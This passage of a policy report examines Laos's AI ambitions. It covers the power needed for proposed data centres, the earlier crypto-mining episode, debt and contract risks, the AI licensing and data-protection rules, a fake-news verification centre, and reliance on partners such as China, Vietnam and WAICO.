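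Many of the upcoming plants also have buyers. Laos expects to finish 34 more projects for Vietnam, totalling 5,497 MW, before 2030. Thai investors are building another 3,613 MW, according to The Nation's *Thai funding deepens Laos energy ties amid global uncertainty*, and Thailand will presumably buy much of the output.

EDL has also signed an MoU with Singapore's Tuas Power and a Lao company to study exports of up to 500 MW, mostly hydropower. Tuas Power wants to sell the electricity to customers such as data centres and chip manufacturers in Singapore. Exporting electricity would be a much less risky way for Laos to profit from AI, since others would pay for the buildings and computers. But Laos would get little of the skilled work that its investment plan is meant to bring.

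EDL controls only part of the power system. It is the sole buyer in the domestic market and the main retailer, but it held 13.25% of the generation market in 2025, according to Water Power Magazine's *Hydropower anchors Laos power expansion as exports surge and diversification gathers pace*. China Southern Power Grid owns 90% of EDL-T, the transmission company. MTC signs the data-centre MoUs, but the Ministry of Industry and Commerce is responsible for energy policy. That ministry absorbed the energy ministry in 2025, according to Laotian Times' *Lao National Assembly Session Concludes 9th Ordinary Session* (2025).

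The domestic grid is also in poor condition. Much of it dates from the 1970s, and a doctor at one of Vientiane's main public hospitals described a ventilator stopping during a power cut. A large data centre would normally have its own high-voltage connection and backup generators, so power cuts would affect it less than they affect a hospital. But the government would find it hard to explain why a foreign company's servers had reliable power when public hospitals did not.

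### How much a data centre would use

A 1 GW data centre running at 90% of capacity would use about 7.9 TWh a year (0.9 GW × 8,760 hours). A 2 MW centre running at the same rate would use about 16 GWh.

Comparing these with dry-season output takes some guesswork, because the available figures are annual. If the six driest months provide 35% of the year's hydropower and half of its coal power, total output in those months would be about 19.7 TWh. If the usual 78% of that were exported, 4.3 TWh would be left for Laos.

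| | 2 MW centre | 1 GW centre |
|---|---|---|
| Use in a year | 16 GWh | 7.9 TWh |
| As a share of Lao consumption (11.6 TWh) | 0.14% | 68% |
| As a share of Lao generation (51 TWh) | 0.03% | 15% |
| Use in six dry months | 8 GWh | 3.9 TWh |
| As a share of estimated dry-season output (19.7 TWh) | 0.04% | 20% |
| As a share of the part left for Laos (4.3 TWh) | 0.2% | 92% |

The last two rows depend on the 35% assumption, but the domestic supply could not support a 1 GW centre under any plausible assumption. The annual comparison is more reliable. Consumption has probably grown since 2023, and in 2021 the energy ministry expected growth of up to 10% a year, according to Laotian Times' *Electricity Exports On the Rise as Laos Powers Up ASEAN* (2021). At 10% a year, Laos would use about 15.4 TWh in 2026, and a 1 GW centre would still increase that by half.

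A first phase of 50 MW would be far more manageable. It would use about 0.4 TWh a year, or 3.4% of the 2023 figure. EDL would have to plan for this demand but would not need to rebuild the power system to supply it.

### What "green" would require

Laos already runs short of electricity in the dry season. It spent more than $177 million on seasonal electricity imports in 2024, despite being a large net exporter. According to the Straits Times, the World Bank has found that output fell short of domestic demand and export contracts on several occasions. I-TRACK Foundation puts imports at about 1.8 TWh a year, mostly from Thailand. A 1 GW data centre would need more than twice that in six dry months.

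A new 500-kilovolt line to China, which can carry up to 1,500 MW in either direction, should help by letting Laos buy power from Yunnan province when its own reservoirs are low. But Yunnan also depends heavily on hydropower and has its dry season at about the same time. Power from Thailand comes largely from gas. Laos's own coal plants supply about a quarter of its generation, although the largest sells mainly to Thailand.

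Whether a data centre counts as green therefore depends on how its owner does the accounting. Under the easier, annual method, the owner buys enough certificates to match the year's consumption, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation. A centre could buy certificates from a dam in September and run on imported gas power in April. Laos has no mandatory national system for tracking certificates, but an international one already operates there.

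Hourly matching is stricter because it requires renewable power on the same grid at the time the centre uses it. Solar power suits the sunny dry months. A 1 GW centre would use 21.6 GWh a day, and a kilowatt of solar panels in Laos produces an average of 3.87 kWh a day, so the owner would need about 5.6 GW of panels. That is more than a third of what the master plan foresees by 2059, and the owner would also need enough batteries for the night. A 2 MW centre would need about 11 MW of panels, which a developer could realistically build next to it.

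Low-carbon electricity can also do serious local damage. Saigoneer's *How Laos's Dams Are Powering Vietnam, Other ASEAN Nations Despite Mekong Concerns* reports that the Xayaburi dam on the Mekong has drawn criticism for harming fisheries downstream and trapping the nutrient-rich sediment that river life needs. When dams suddenly release water to meet peaks in electricity demand, they can also flood the nests of birds that breed on river beaches. Damage to fisheries can leave people along the river with less fish to eat and sell, and those in the way of a reservoir lose their homes and land. Dams can also collapse, as one did in southern Laos in 2018, killing dozens of people.

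A data centre adds little to this harm if it uses surplus power from an existing dam, but much more if it needs a new one. Climate change makes relying on new dams even riskier. According to PreventionWeb's *Lao PDR climate change institutional assessment (CCIA)*, the World Bank expects climate change to reduce hydropower capacity, shift seasonal output and make dam failures more likely.

### What happened with cryptocurrency miners

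Laos has tried selling electricity to computing companies before. In September 2021 the government authorised six firms to mine and trade cryptocurrency on a trial basis. Miners run computers around the clock to earn new coins, and electricity is their main running cost. China had just banned the business, while Laos had more electricity than it could sell. The government hoped to collect fees and taxes, and EDL would get a large new customer.

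The surplus did not last. In August 2023, after a hot, dry spell pushed up demand and cut hydropower output, EDL said it would stop supplying miners. Some firms had also fallen behind on their fees. EDL cut the supply gradually. In October 2025, deputy energy minister Chanthaboun Soukaloun said miners were still using about 150 MW, down from a peak of 500 MW, and that supply would end by early 2026. By then the government had decided that mining contributed too little to the economy compared with other industries. It is unclear whether EDL met the deadline.

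If the miners had run constantly at their peak, they would have used about 4.4 TWh a year, more than a third of domestic consumption in 2023. The proposed 1 GW centre would draw twice as much power at full load.

In one way, data centres suit Lao hydropower less well than miners did. A miner can switch off for the dry season and lose only its earnings, but a cloud service that hosts a bank's records has to run all year. AI training falls in between, because developers can save their progress and pause, but expensive chips then sit idle. But electricity is a smaller part of a data centre's costs, so it can afford to pay more per kilowatt-hour, and its owners can't easily move the building abroad. EDL's experience with miners is still a good reason to be careful about treating a few wet years as a permanent surplus.

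### The Electricity Law revision

The revised Electricity Law that the cabinet endorsed in September could matter more to a data-centre developer than the AI strategy. Xinhua does not report what would change, but the revision could let large users buy electricity directly from a power plant instead of through EDL, or set which users lose supply first in a shortage.

According to I-TRACK Foundation, officials have also been working on a feed-in tariff, which is a guaranteed price for solar and wind power, and on a ten-year electricity strategy covering the same period as the AI strategy. A feed-in tariff could bring in more dry-season solar power, but it would need funding that EDL cannot provide.

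### Who would pay, and who would carry the risk

Public and publicly guaranteed debt was about 87% of GDP in 2025, according to a World Bank estimate reported by CafeF. The IMF's *Lao People's Democratic Republic 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) gives 80.6%, and the Lao authorities say 82%. The three may define debt or measure GDP differently. On the IMF's figures, the ratio has fallen from 116% in 2022, but the IMF still calls the debt unsustainable, partly because Laos relies on China to keep postponing repayments. Debt service will be about 13% of GDP in 2026, according to the World Bank's *Lao Economic Monitor, Jun 2026* (2026).

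The state can't afford to build a 1 GW centre itself. Based on Viettel's centre near Hanoi, it would cost about $11 billion, or 58% of the GDP that the IMF projects for Laos in 2026. When Laos returned to the international bond market in November 2025, it paid 11.25% interest to borrow $300 million. At that rate, interest on $11 billion would be about $1.2 billion a year, a third of expected government revenue. A 2 MW centre would cost about $22 million at the same cost per megawatt, which a private company or a donor could afford.

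EDL is also heavily in debt. It borrowed to expand the grid and has long sold electricity in Laos for less than it costs to supply. The government has been raising tariffs to repair EDL's finances, and the IMF expected a further increase of 30% in 2026. Selling cheap electricity to a data centre would work against this effort and be unfair to households, who would pay more while a company with foreign customers got a discount.

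Private finance would keep the construction loan off the government's books, but much of the risk could still fall on EDL. Suppose EDL signs a long contract to buy power from a new dam to supply a data centre. If the centre closes or uses less power than planned, EDL still has to pay the dam's owner, possibly in dollars, even if it can't resell the power. If a dry year leaves the dam short of water, EDL may have to import expensive electricity or compensate the centre.

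In their debt stress test, the IMF and World Bank assume that the state has to take on 35% of the value of existing public-private partnerships, which would add 26.5% of GDP to public debt. At the same rate, an $11 billion centre built as a partnership would add about $3.9 billion, or 20% of GDP, to public debt.

A well-written contract could put most of this risk on the developer. EDL could ask for a large deposit, minimum monthly payments in dollars and full payment in advance for new lines and substations. It could also keep the right to reduce supply in a severe drought. These terms would deter some investors, but probably those least able to finish a project.

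### Fibre, chips and customers

Laos has no coast where submarine cables can land, so its international data traffic goes mostly over land through its neighbours. In mid-2025 it had 18 cross-border links, including six with Thailand, five with Vietnam and three with China, according to Internet Laos' *Laos Strengthens Digital Backbone with New Cross-Border Links*. Having several routes gives some protection if one fails, but the number of links doesn't show how much data they can carry. The quality of these connections matters less for training AI models, which can take days or weeks, than for services that have to answer users quickly.

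Access to chips may be a bigger obstacle. Under US rules introduced in October 2023, exporters need a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Laos and some other countries. The rules have changed several times since, so a developer would need to be sure it could get the chips before ordering a building. Chinese chips are an alternative, though they are generally less capable and some Western customers would avoid them.

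Finally, a 1 GW centre would need more revenue than customers in Laos could provide. The Lao telecoms sector earned a little over 5 trillion kip in 2024, or about $230 million. At the average export price, the centre's electricity alone would cost more than twice that. Nearly all the revenue would have to come from abroad, probably from one or two very large technology companies, and none has publicly committed to buying computing power in Laos.

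## What rules already govern AI in Laos, and what do they leave out?

Laos has no AI law, and the government has shown no public sign of planning one. Companies that sell AI services need a licence from MTC, and general laws on data protection, cybercrime and cybersecurity cover some uses of AI. But no Lao law is known to require a public office to tell people when it has used AI in a decision about them.

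### The licence for AI businesses

The most direct rule is Decision No. 3643 on digital technology businesses, which MTC issued on 29 September 2025 while it was still drafting the strategy. Rajah & Tann's *Regional Round-Up* for the third quarter of 2025 lists the 14 kinds of business it covers, which include AI, data centres and cloud services as well as ordinary trades such as selling and repairing equipment. The decision merged five narrower ones from 2016 and 2017, according to a Japanese-language briefing by the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2025).

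A company applies for a licence from MTC or its provincial office. It needs an office in Laos, qualified staff, enough capital for its size and a workable business plan, and its owners must not be facing prosecution or bankruptcy. The application includes a feasibility study and statements from a Lao bank account. MTC normally issues the licence within 15 working days, or 30 for the most powerful data centres. The company must then accept regular inspections and pay for the inspectors' travel, hotels and meals.

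Five of the 14 types face extra conditions. A company that teaches computing, for example, has to show that its classrooms are well lit and ventilated. AI is not one of the five, so the decision does not require a company that sells a bank an AI tool for assessing loans to show that the tool is accurate or treats applicants fairly. MTC checks whether the company is sound, which is useful but does not ensure that its models are good.

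AI licences last one year. Permanent licences for data centres last three to five years, with shorter terms for more powerful centres. This could be a problem for the 1 GW proposal, because the licence would run out long before the owner had repaid a construction loan. Renewal may be a formality, but a lender would want a written guarantee of it.

Neither law firm describes any penalties for breaking the decision, though MTC can presumably refuse to renew a licence. For comparison, the commerce ministry fines a company 5 million kip (about US$235) for running an online marketplace without approval, according to Rajah & Tann's *Regional Round-Up 2025* (2026). A fine of that size would be too small to deter a data-centre investor.

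The decision regulates businesses that provide services, so a ministry using AI in its own work probably doesn't need a licence, but the company supplying the tool probably does. It is less clear which rules apply to foreign chatbots. A companion decision on digital platforms, No. 3648, applies to foreign providers that earn money from users in Laos, as the consultant Dino Santaniello explains in Asia IP's *Laos publishes new law on cybersecurity* (2026). But it covers intermediaries such as shopping sites and social networks, and a chatbot is not clearly either.

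### Data protection

The Law on Electronic Data Protection dates from 2017 and applies to ministries as well as companies. It divides data into three classes, according to Tilleke & Gibbins, a law firm with an office in Laos. Anyone may use general data if they name the source. Using sensitive data, such as medical histories and financial details, requires the person's consent. Nobody may electronically collect or use prohibited data, which includes ethnicity, religious beliefs, political opinions and criminal records.

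The last category has an awkward effect on AI. It should stop an office from feeding people's religion into a system that ranks applications. It would also stop the office from checking whether the system refuses Hmong applicants more often than ethnic Lao ones, because that check needs a record of ethnicity. (The police must keep criminal records somehow, so there are presumably exceptions, or the state does not apply the ban to itself.)

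On a strict reading, an official who pastes someone's medical history into LaoAI needs that person's consent. Sending the data abroad also requires consent, but summaries of the law disagree about whose. The law firm Tilleke & Gibbins says it is the consent of the person the data describes. Digital Watch's *Laos' law on electronic data protection No. 25/NA* says it is that of the "data administrator", the organisation that manages the data, which would let a ministry approve its own transfer. Tilleke & Gibbins is probably the better guide. Most officials cannot tell whether the transfer rule applies to LaoAI, because the location of its servers is not public.

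Enforcement looks weak. The fine for using data without consent is 15 million kip (about US$700), though serious cases can lead to criminal charges and officials can face disciplinary action. After a breach, an organisation must notify LaoCERT, MTC's computer emergency team, but it does not have to tell the people whose data leaked. MTC is also the law's regulator, so it would be responsible for investigating if LaoAI, a tool it promotes, mishandled personal data.

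MTC is considering a revision that may borrow from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Rajah & Tann list an amendment among their examples from the draft legislative plan for 2026–2030, so it has a reasonable chance of reaching the Assembly.

### Cybercrime and cybersecurity

The 2015 cybercrime law lets the authorities search computer systems, collect digital evidence and order its preservation, according to Digital Watch's *Laos' Law on Prevention and Combating Cyber Crime (2015)*. Penalties range from fines to prison. These powers help investigators deal with fraud that uses AI, such as a cloned voice asking a relative for money, because they can pursue the fraud without proving how the criminal made the recording.

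The Assembly approved amendments to this law at the session that ended on 21 October 2026. Xinhua's *Lao parliament wraps up 2nd ordinary session with key plans, law approvals* (2026) does not report what they change, so it is unclear whether they mention deepfakes. The constitution gives the president 30 days to promulgate a law or send it back, but publication can take much longer. For example, the Assembly passed the cybersecurity law in June 2025, but it did not appear in the official gazette until 20 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann's *Regional Round-Up* for the first quarter of that year.

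That law requires every organisation in Laos, whatever its size, to report security incidents immediately, train its staff and keep backups. Organisations that run critical systems in fields such as banking, energy and telecoms have further duties, including control over outside suppliers. MTC will decide which organisations these are. G-Chat's operator would be an obvious candidate, since ministries use G-Chat for official business.

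Santaniello points out that the law contains no technical standards. It also leaves the details of penalties to later regulations, so companies can't yet tell what penalty they would face for a breach. The law defines cybersecurity in terms of attacks, damage and keeping systems available, so the reporting duty probably does not apply when a chatbot invents an article of law.

Under this law, the government also plans to run a National Cybersecurity Operations System that will use AI, data analysis and human experts to monitor threats around the clock. It is unclear from the law whether the system is running. Vientiane Times reported in January 2026 that Laos had established a Cyber Security Operations Centre, which may be the same system or an early part of it.

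### The constitution, and whether an AI law is coming

The English translation of the Lao National Assembly's *Constitution of the Lao People's Democratic Republic* (2025) does not mention AI, although UNESCO reported that recent amendments refer to it. Article 24 commits the state to promoting science, technology and innovation, and Article 46 gives citizens the right to use technological advances within the law. UNESCO may have meant these broader clauses or an earlier draft of the amendments. Either way, the constitution contains no rule about AI that a citizen could rely on.

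The legislative programme for 2026–2030 has 91 laws. KPL's *Laos National Assembly Targets 91 Laws in Major Reform Push Through 2030* (2026) counts 20 new laws and 71 revisions, while Vietnam News Agency counts 19 and 72. No full list is public. Rajah & Tann's review of the draft plan names ten of the 20 new laws, none of them on AI. It lists the other ten only by area, with eight on the economy and two on administration and justice, so an AI law could still be among the ten. None of the eight laws that passed in October was an AI law.

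An AI law would be likely to pass if it were on the Assembly's legislative programme, because the previous Assembly completed about 91% of its programme. The government can also propose laws outside the programme, and the final AI strategy might call for an AI law. But drafting has not visibly begun, and even if it started soon, Laos would probably not have one until around 2028.

### When LaoAI helps to refuse an application

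Suppose a woman asks a district office for a welfare payment. An official pastes her application into LaoAI and asks for a draft reply. The draft refuses the payment, citing an article of law that doesn't exist, and the official signs it without checking.

Her best protection is an old one, Article 42 of the constitution, which lets her complain and requires the authorities to deal with the complaint by the procedures set in law. Because an official signed the letter, she is challenging an ordinary administrative decision and doesn't have to prove anything about AI. The more specific digital laws help her much less.

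| Rule | What it gives her | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution, Article 42 | A right to complain and have the complaint considered | No duty to tell her about the AI, and no deadline in the article itself |
| Data protection law | Access to her data and correction of errors in it | No listed right to an explanation or a fresh human review |
| Cybersecurity law | Some protection of the office's systems and records | Wrong answers from a system that is working normally |
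| Cybercrime law | An investigation if someone tampered with her file | Honest mistakes |
| Decision No. 3643 | MTC oversight of the company that supplies the tool | No known accuracy test or remedy for the public |

The data protection law would be more useful if the office had her income wrong, because she could have the figure corrected and apply again. But her figures are right, and the mistake is in the legal reasoning. If the official used her financial details without consent, the office might owe a fine, but that would not reverse the refusal.

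She would probably never learn that LaoAI was involved. Whoever reviews her complaint wouldn't either, unless the official mentioned it or the office kept the prompt. If the same invented article appeared in letters from thirty districts, each office would treat it as one clerk's mistake.

Vietnam's binding AI law is a better starting point. The text in Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)* defines an "affected person" as anyone whose rights, property or access to services an AI system affects, even indirectly. It also requires human control over all decisions by AI systems. But this requirement alone would not have protected the woman in the example, because a human controlled the decision and still signed it. The GDPR's best-known rule on automated decisions has much the same limit, because it mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

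Two modest duties would help her more: stating on the letter that AI helped draft it, and keeping the prompt and the draft for a year or two. MTC could include both in its instructions for LaoAI without waiting for the Assembly, though a government decree would carry more weight with other ministries. The planned law on administrative procedure, which Rajah & Tann describe as a framework for challenging official decisions, would also give her complaint clearer steps, whether or not AI wrote the letter.

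### The ASEAN guide and the UNESCO recommendation

Laos also draws on two voluntary standards. ASEAN's technology ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in 2024. It is written mainly for organisations that build or use AI, and its seven principles include transparency, fairness and accountability. It advises organisations to consider how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do, then decide whether a person should make each decision, supervise the system and step in when needed, or leave it to run alone. Under that approach, LaoAI could suggest a report title with little supervision, but someone would need to check the facts and the law before signing a refusal of welfare.

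UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, the basis of the readiness assessment, calls on governments to do more. Under it, people should know when a public decision relies on AI and be able to request an explanation. It also opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which a state rates citizens by their behaviour. Laos is one of 77 countries using UNESCO's assessment tools, according to The Laotian Times.

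Neither document gives Lao citizens rights they can enforce, but MTC could copy their wording on the duty to inform people into the strategy or the revised data law with little drafting.

### Fraud, fake news and who checks the facts

Santisouk's July 2026 proposals, which include an AI verification centre for fake news, are meant to counter increasingly sophisticated disinformation, online fraud and cyberattacks, according to Vientiane Times. None of the proposals has a reported budget or legal basis. It is also unclear who would run the centre, or whether it could have posts removed or only advise the public.

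Fraud is a serious problem. The police detained 4,482 suspects of 25 nationalities, including 779 Lao, in 44 operations in the first half of 2026, according to Laotian Times' *Laos Arrests More Than 4,400 in Cybercrime Crackdown* (2026). In late July, the public security ministry told owners of buildings used for online gambling to help hold suspects there until the police finish investigating, according to Xinhua's *Laos tightens crackdown on cybercrime, online fraud* (2026).

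These figures count people arrested in raids, including for illegal gambling. They don't show how many scams used deepfakes or how much false news circulates in Lao. They are good evidence for spending more to fight fraud, but fairly weak evidence for a centre that judges news.

There is still a reasonable case for the centre. Foreign platforms have little commercial reason to employ many moderators who read Lao. During a flood, a fake evacuation order could send people onto a dangerous road. A public body that can phone the provincial governor is well placed to correct it within minutes.

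The case against it comes from how Laos already treats online speech. Article 45 of the constitution protects free speech only where it does not break the law, and Article 23 bans uses of the media that harm national interests. ECCIL (2022), the European chamber of commerce in Laos, lists a 2014 decree on internet information and 2020 instructions on social media among the country's digital rules. The decree prohibits false information directed against the party and the government. According to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Laos*, the data protection law also requires those who provide and manage data to make sure it does not affect national stability or social order.

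Press-freedom and human-rights organisations are highly critical of these rules. Freedom House rates Laos "Not Free", and Reporters Without Borders has for years placed it in the bottom quarter of its press freedom index. In the best-known case, a court sentenced Houayheuang Xayabouly to five years in prison in 2019 after she posted a Facebook video criticising the official response to floods. Amnesty International called for her release. The government says it needs the rules to protect security and social order.

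The newer cybersecurity law could add to these concerns because it requires organisations that publish information online, including non-profits, to register with MTC. Santaniello says the authorities will need to clarify how far this requirement goes. It could simply give MTC someone to contact when a website is hacked, or, if applied broadly, give the state a list of everyone running a community news page. The monitoring system would also amount to surveillance if it read people's messages rather than just looking for malicious traffic, and the published descriptions don't say which data it will collect.

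A verification centre would therefore work in a country where people can face criminal consequences if their statements are called false. Labelling content as AI-generated makes this worse if the police treat the label as proof, since detectors make mistakes and the accused may be unable to examine the software. In a case like the flood video, a good centre would have to be able to conclude that an embarrassing video was genuine and say so publicly while ministers were denying it. The proposal includes no Lao body with that independence.

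MTC could get most of the benefit by starting with fraud. Banks and telecoms companies can often confirm within hours that a payment request or a cloned voice is fake, and almost nobody objects to fraud warnings. Checking news, by contrast, would require the ministry to publish its reasons for each verdict and allow appeals to someone outside the ministry.

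## Which foreign partners is Laos relying on, and can it stay neutral between them?

Laos gets most of its digital technology from abroad. Vietnam is strongest in mobile networks and identity records, China in AI software, and South Korea and the UN agencies in training. In September the cabinet said it wanted to maintain "technological neutrality". Laos can probably keep accepting help from all its partners, but in some areas it would have no ready replacement if one of them withdrew.

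### What "technological neutrality" could mean

Kiryanov, citing Vientiane Times, gives the cabinet's principle in Russian as "нейтральности в технологическом сотрудничестве", literally "neutrality in technological cooperation". The original Lao and English wordings have not been found, so it would be unwise to read much into individual words. The phrase has three plausible readings.

The cabinet may have meant that Laos will work with China, Vietnam, Thailand, the United States and others without favoring any of them. This reading fits Kiryanov's wording best, because the phrase directly follows an instruction about investment and international cooperation.

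Neutrality may have meant having no preferred supplier. Ministries would then choose companies by open competition, and Chinese firms could win every contract if they made the best offers. This does not fit well with how Laos has found partners so far, since donors bring their own systems and there is no report of a tender for the health AI study.

"Technology neutrality" may instead have meant that the state doesn't favour any particular technology, as it usually does in telecoms regulation. The state sets a goal, such as a minimum internet speed, and lets companies decide whether to use fibre, radio or satellites. If the Lao original used this standard term, the phrase has little to do with foreign policy.

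### What each partner supplies

| Partner | Project | What Laos gets | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI cooperation centre with Guangxi | Technical cooperation; no budget public | Launched September 2025 |
| China | National health AI platform | MoU for a feasibility study | Signed February 2026 |
| Vietnam | Viettel's share in Unitel | Investment and expertise | Operating |
| Vietnam | Population and identity card system | Equipment and software | Handed over October 2026 |
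| Thailand | AIS's stake in Lao Telecom | Investment of US$43.35 million | Approved by AIS; no completion date |
| South Korea | Digital skills for civil servants | US$9.9 million, including a training centre | 2025–2029 |
| Australia | Workshop on Lao-language data | Training | Held December 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Menas Capital hub; cybersecurity with Kaspersky Middle East | Two MoUs | Signed February 2026 |
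| UN agencies | AI readiness assessment, digital government project, training | Advice and training | Assessment complete; project launched June 2026 |

China's AI cooperation runs largely through Guangxi, the region that borders Vietnam. Laos agreed to the joint centre on 23 February 2025, according to Internet in Laos, which describes it as a channel for technology and language work. Official material calls the centre the first of its kind between China and ASEAN. Guangxi has since announced AI cooperation with eight ASEAN countries, so Laos is one partner in a regional programme. Deputy technology minister Saysana Sitthiphone led a delegation to Guangxi's capital, Nanning, in the month the centre opened. The Star's *Laos moves into digital age with ‘Three Hubs’ vision* reports that Laos plans regional hubs for digital technology, green energy and logistics under China's Belt and Road programme.

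The health platform could matter more than the centre. The three Chinese partners in the study are 520 Medical Service, the China-ASEAN Information Harbor and the Zhenjiang Institute of Advanced Equipment. They will look at using AI for health screening, disease analysis, public health management and digitising medical records, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council. The Information Harbor has already worked on the national language model and a cloud centre for Laos, so it could gain a role in patients' records as well.

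Vietnam's role is older and already part of daily life. The state-owned group Viettel holds 49% of Unitel, which Vietnamese media describe as the leading Lao operator. On 9 October 2026 Vietnam's prime minister, Le Minh Hung, visited Unitel and suggested that Viettel's business in Laos move from selling services to building a "digital ecosystem" with the Lao government. Vietnam had handed over the identity system the day before, according to Internet in Laos. The two countries had also discussed cloud services, data centres, high-performance computing and AI skills in November 2025.

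Reports differ on the size of the stake that the Thai operator AIS is buying in Lao Telecom. Most give 24.01%, held indirectly, but Internet in Laos cites one headline that gave 49%. Both figures are probably right, because 49% of a holding company that owns 49% of Lao Telecom would be an indirect stake of 24.01%. If AIS is buying from an existing shareholder, the money will go to that shareholder rather than into new towers.

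South Korea's programme has the clearest public budget of the aid projects. Its aid agency, KOICA, is providing US$9.9 million over five years for digital skills in the civil service and a Digital Human Resources Development Center, The Laotian Times reported. No target for the number of trainees is public. Thailand's Digital Economy Promotion Agency also helped MTC and a UN training centre organise the AI governance course at which Burkhanov spoke.

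Laos's cooperation with the United Arab Emirates is the least developed. Laotian Times' *Laos, United Arab Emirates to Cooperate on Digital, AI, Cybersecurity, Economy* (2026) reports that the finance ministry's MoU with Kaspersky Middle East covers technical training and protection for financial platforms and online transactions. Kaspersky is a Russian company whose software the United States banned from sale in 2024, so Laos is evidently not limiting itself to suppliers that Washington accepts.

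### What WAICO is and what Laos has signed

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body that China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Laos was one of 29 countries that signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, six weeks after MTC consulted other bodies on China's invitation. Foreign minister Thongsavanh Phomvihane signed for Laos. His ministry expects membership to bring investment and technology transfer, according to Vientiane Times' *Laos becomes founding member of global AI cooperation body*. The article adds that membership should also strengthen the partnership with China.

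WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks include training, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and aligning members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards. Nothing in the agreement obliges a member to buy Chinese technology, according to an analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean.

Members must pay an annual contribution. WAICO will base its scale on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Laos left the UN's list of those countries in November, so it may not qualify for the cheapest class, although WAICO can also consider a member's ability to pay. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle what it owes.

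WAICO's Council decides by consensus where it can. Otherwise, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 signatories join, 26 would make a quorum and 18 of those could pass a decision, so fewer than half the members could outvote Laos. It is unclear how far such decisions would bind anyone. WAICO has not produced any binding rules yet, though Magliveras thinks it eventually might.

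It is also unclear whether WAICO legally exists. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect. China was the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's approval took effect on 26 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), says the whole agreement took effect that day, but it may have mistaken Russia's approval for the agreement's entry into force. None of these reports mentions a Lao ratification, and until Laos ratifies, its signature commits it to little.

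WAICO has already held its first summit, in Beijing, where Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics and condemned the military use of AI by the United States and Israel, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Laos can avoid taking sides in such arguments, but it will be present at the meetings where they happen.

### WAICO beside ASEAN and UNESCO

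On paper, Laos can belong to WAICO and still follow the ASEAN guide and UNESCO's recommendation. WAICO is not a UN body, but Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier AI governance initiative.

Seven ASEAN members have signed on to WAICO. Vietnam and Brunei did so on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines are not on the membership list in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European office that follows standards policy in China. This could become awkward for Laos, because AI Singapore and the Thai digital agency are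 two of its main sources of regional help on AI governance. If WAICO's standards diverge from ASEAN's, MTC's few specialists will have to learn both.

WAICO's overlap with UNESCO is easier to manage. UNESCO's recommendation is more specific, for example on surveillance, while the purposes Magliveras lists for WAICO are general commitments to safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. A government can satisfy both by following UNESCO's stricter text, but it could also cite WAICO's vaguer purposes when UNESCO's text is inconvenient.

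WAICO may influence Laos more through habit than through rules. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, a column in Singapore's *Business Times*, argues that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without having authority. Training could have this effect, because officials who learn on Chinese systems will probably write tenders that suit those systems. No G7 or EU country has signed, so China would be by far the strongest supplier on WAICO's matching platform. SESEC leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards.

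### How hard each layer would be to replace

Laos is best protected in networks, because its two big operators have different foreign shareholders and Lao owners hold the majority of each. Viettel could stop investing or recall its engineers, but the towers would stay in Laos, and customers could move to Lao Telecom for the price of a SIM card. Buying out a foreign shareholder would also be possible. At the price AIS is paying, the whole 49% holding in Lao Telecom would cost about $88 million. *Internet in Laos* argues that Unitel's direction "is being set from Hanoi". That slightly overstates the evidence, which is a suggestion made during a visit, although it came from the head of a government that owns Viettel.

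Laos's reliance on Vietnam for its identity data system is probably the hardest dependence to undo. Vietnam has handed the system over and presumably can't take it back, but Laos may need Vietnamese engineers to update and repair it. Moving to another system would mean transferring records for up to 7.2 million residents and perhaps retaking fingerprints and reissuing cards. The cost of moving rises with every registration, and the public security ministry was already registering people for digital ID cards at Lao Digital Week in October. It is not public whether those registrations used the Vietnamese system, or who holds its source code and encryption keys. The system had no published rollout schedule in late October, according to Internet in Laos.

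Laos could switch partners most easily in language models. If LaoAI's Chinese partner withdrew, MTC could put another open model behind the same app, provided it had kept the Lao training text and control of the servers. Vientiane Times reported that Santisouk said the platform will strengthen Laos's "digital independence". That depends mainly on whether Lao staff can run and replace the model without the partner. A health platform would be much harder to leave, because hospitals would build up years of records in it.

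**Computing.** The United States is not one of Laos's main AI partners, but it has the most power over this layer because it licenses chip exports. Turning to Chinese chips would increase Laos's reliance on China. Chips that Laos already had would keep working, but developers would have to adapt their software before switching to another make of chip. This would be a serious financial risk for a 1 GW centre, though only a nuisance for a 2 MW one.

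Laos could leave WAICO with little legal difficulty, but doing so would damage its relations with China. Xi Jinping personally launched the organisation, and Laos relies on China, its most important creditor, to keep postponing its debt repayments. Quietly ignoring WAICO's advice on standards would do much less diplomatic harm.

### Do many partners protect a small state?

In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar argues for working with all sides. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led group concerned with the supply chain for chips and AI. Bitabar says it did so because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. The same reasoning applies to Laos, which has even less chance of building everything itself. Rivalry between partners may also improve the offers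 Laos gets, since Vietnam and Thailand both have reasons not to leave the Lao market to China.

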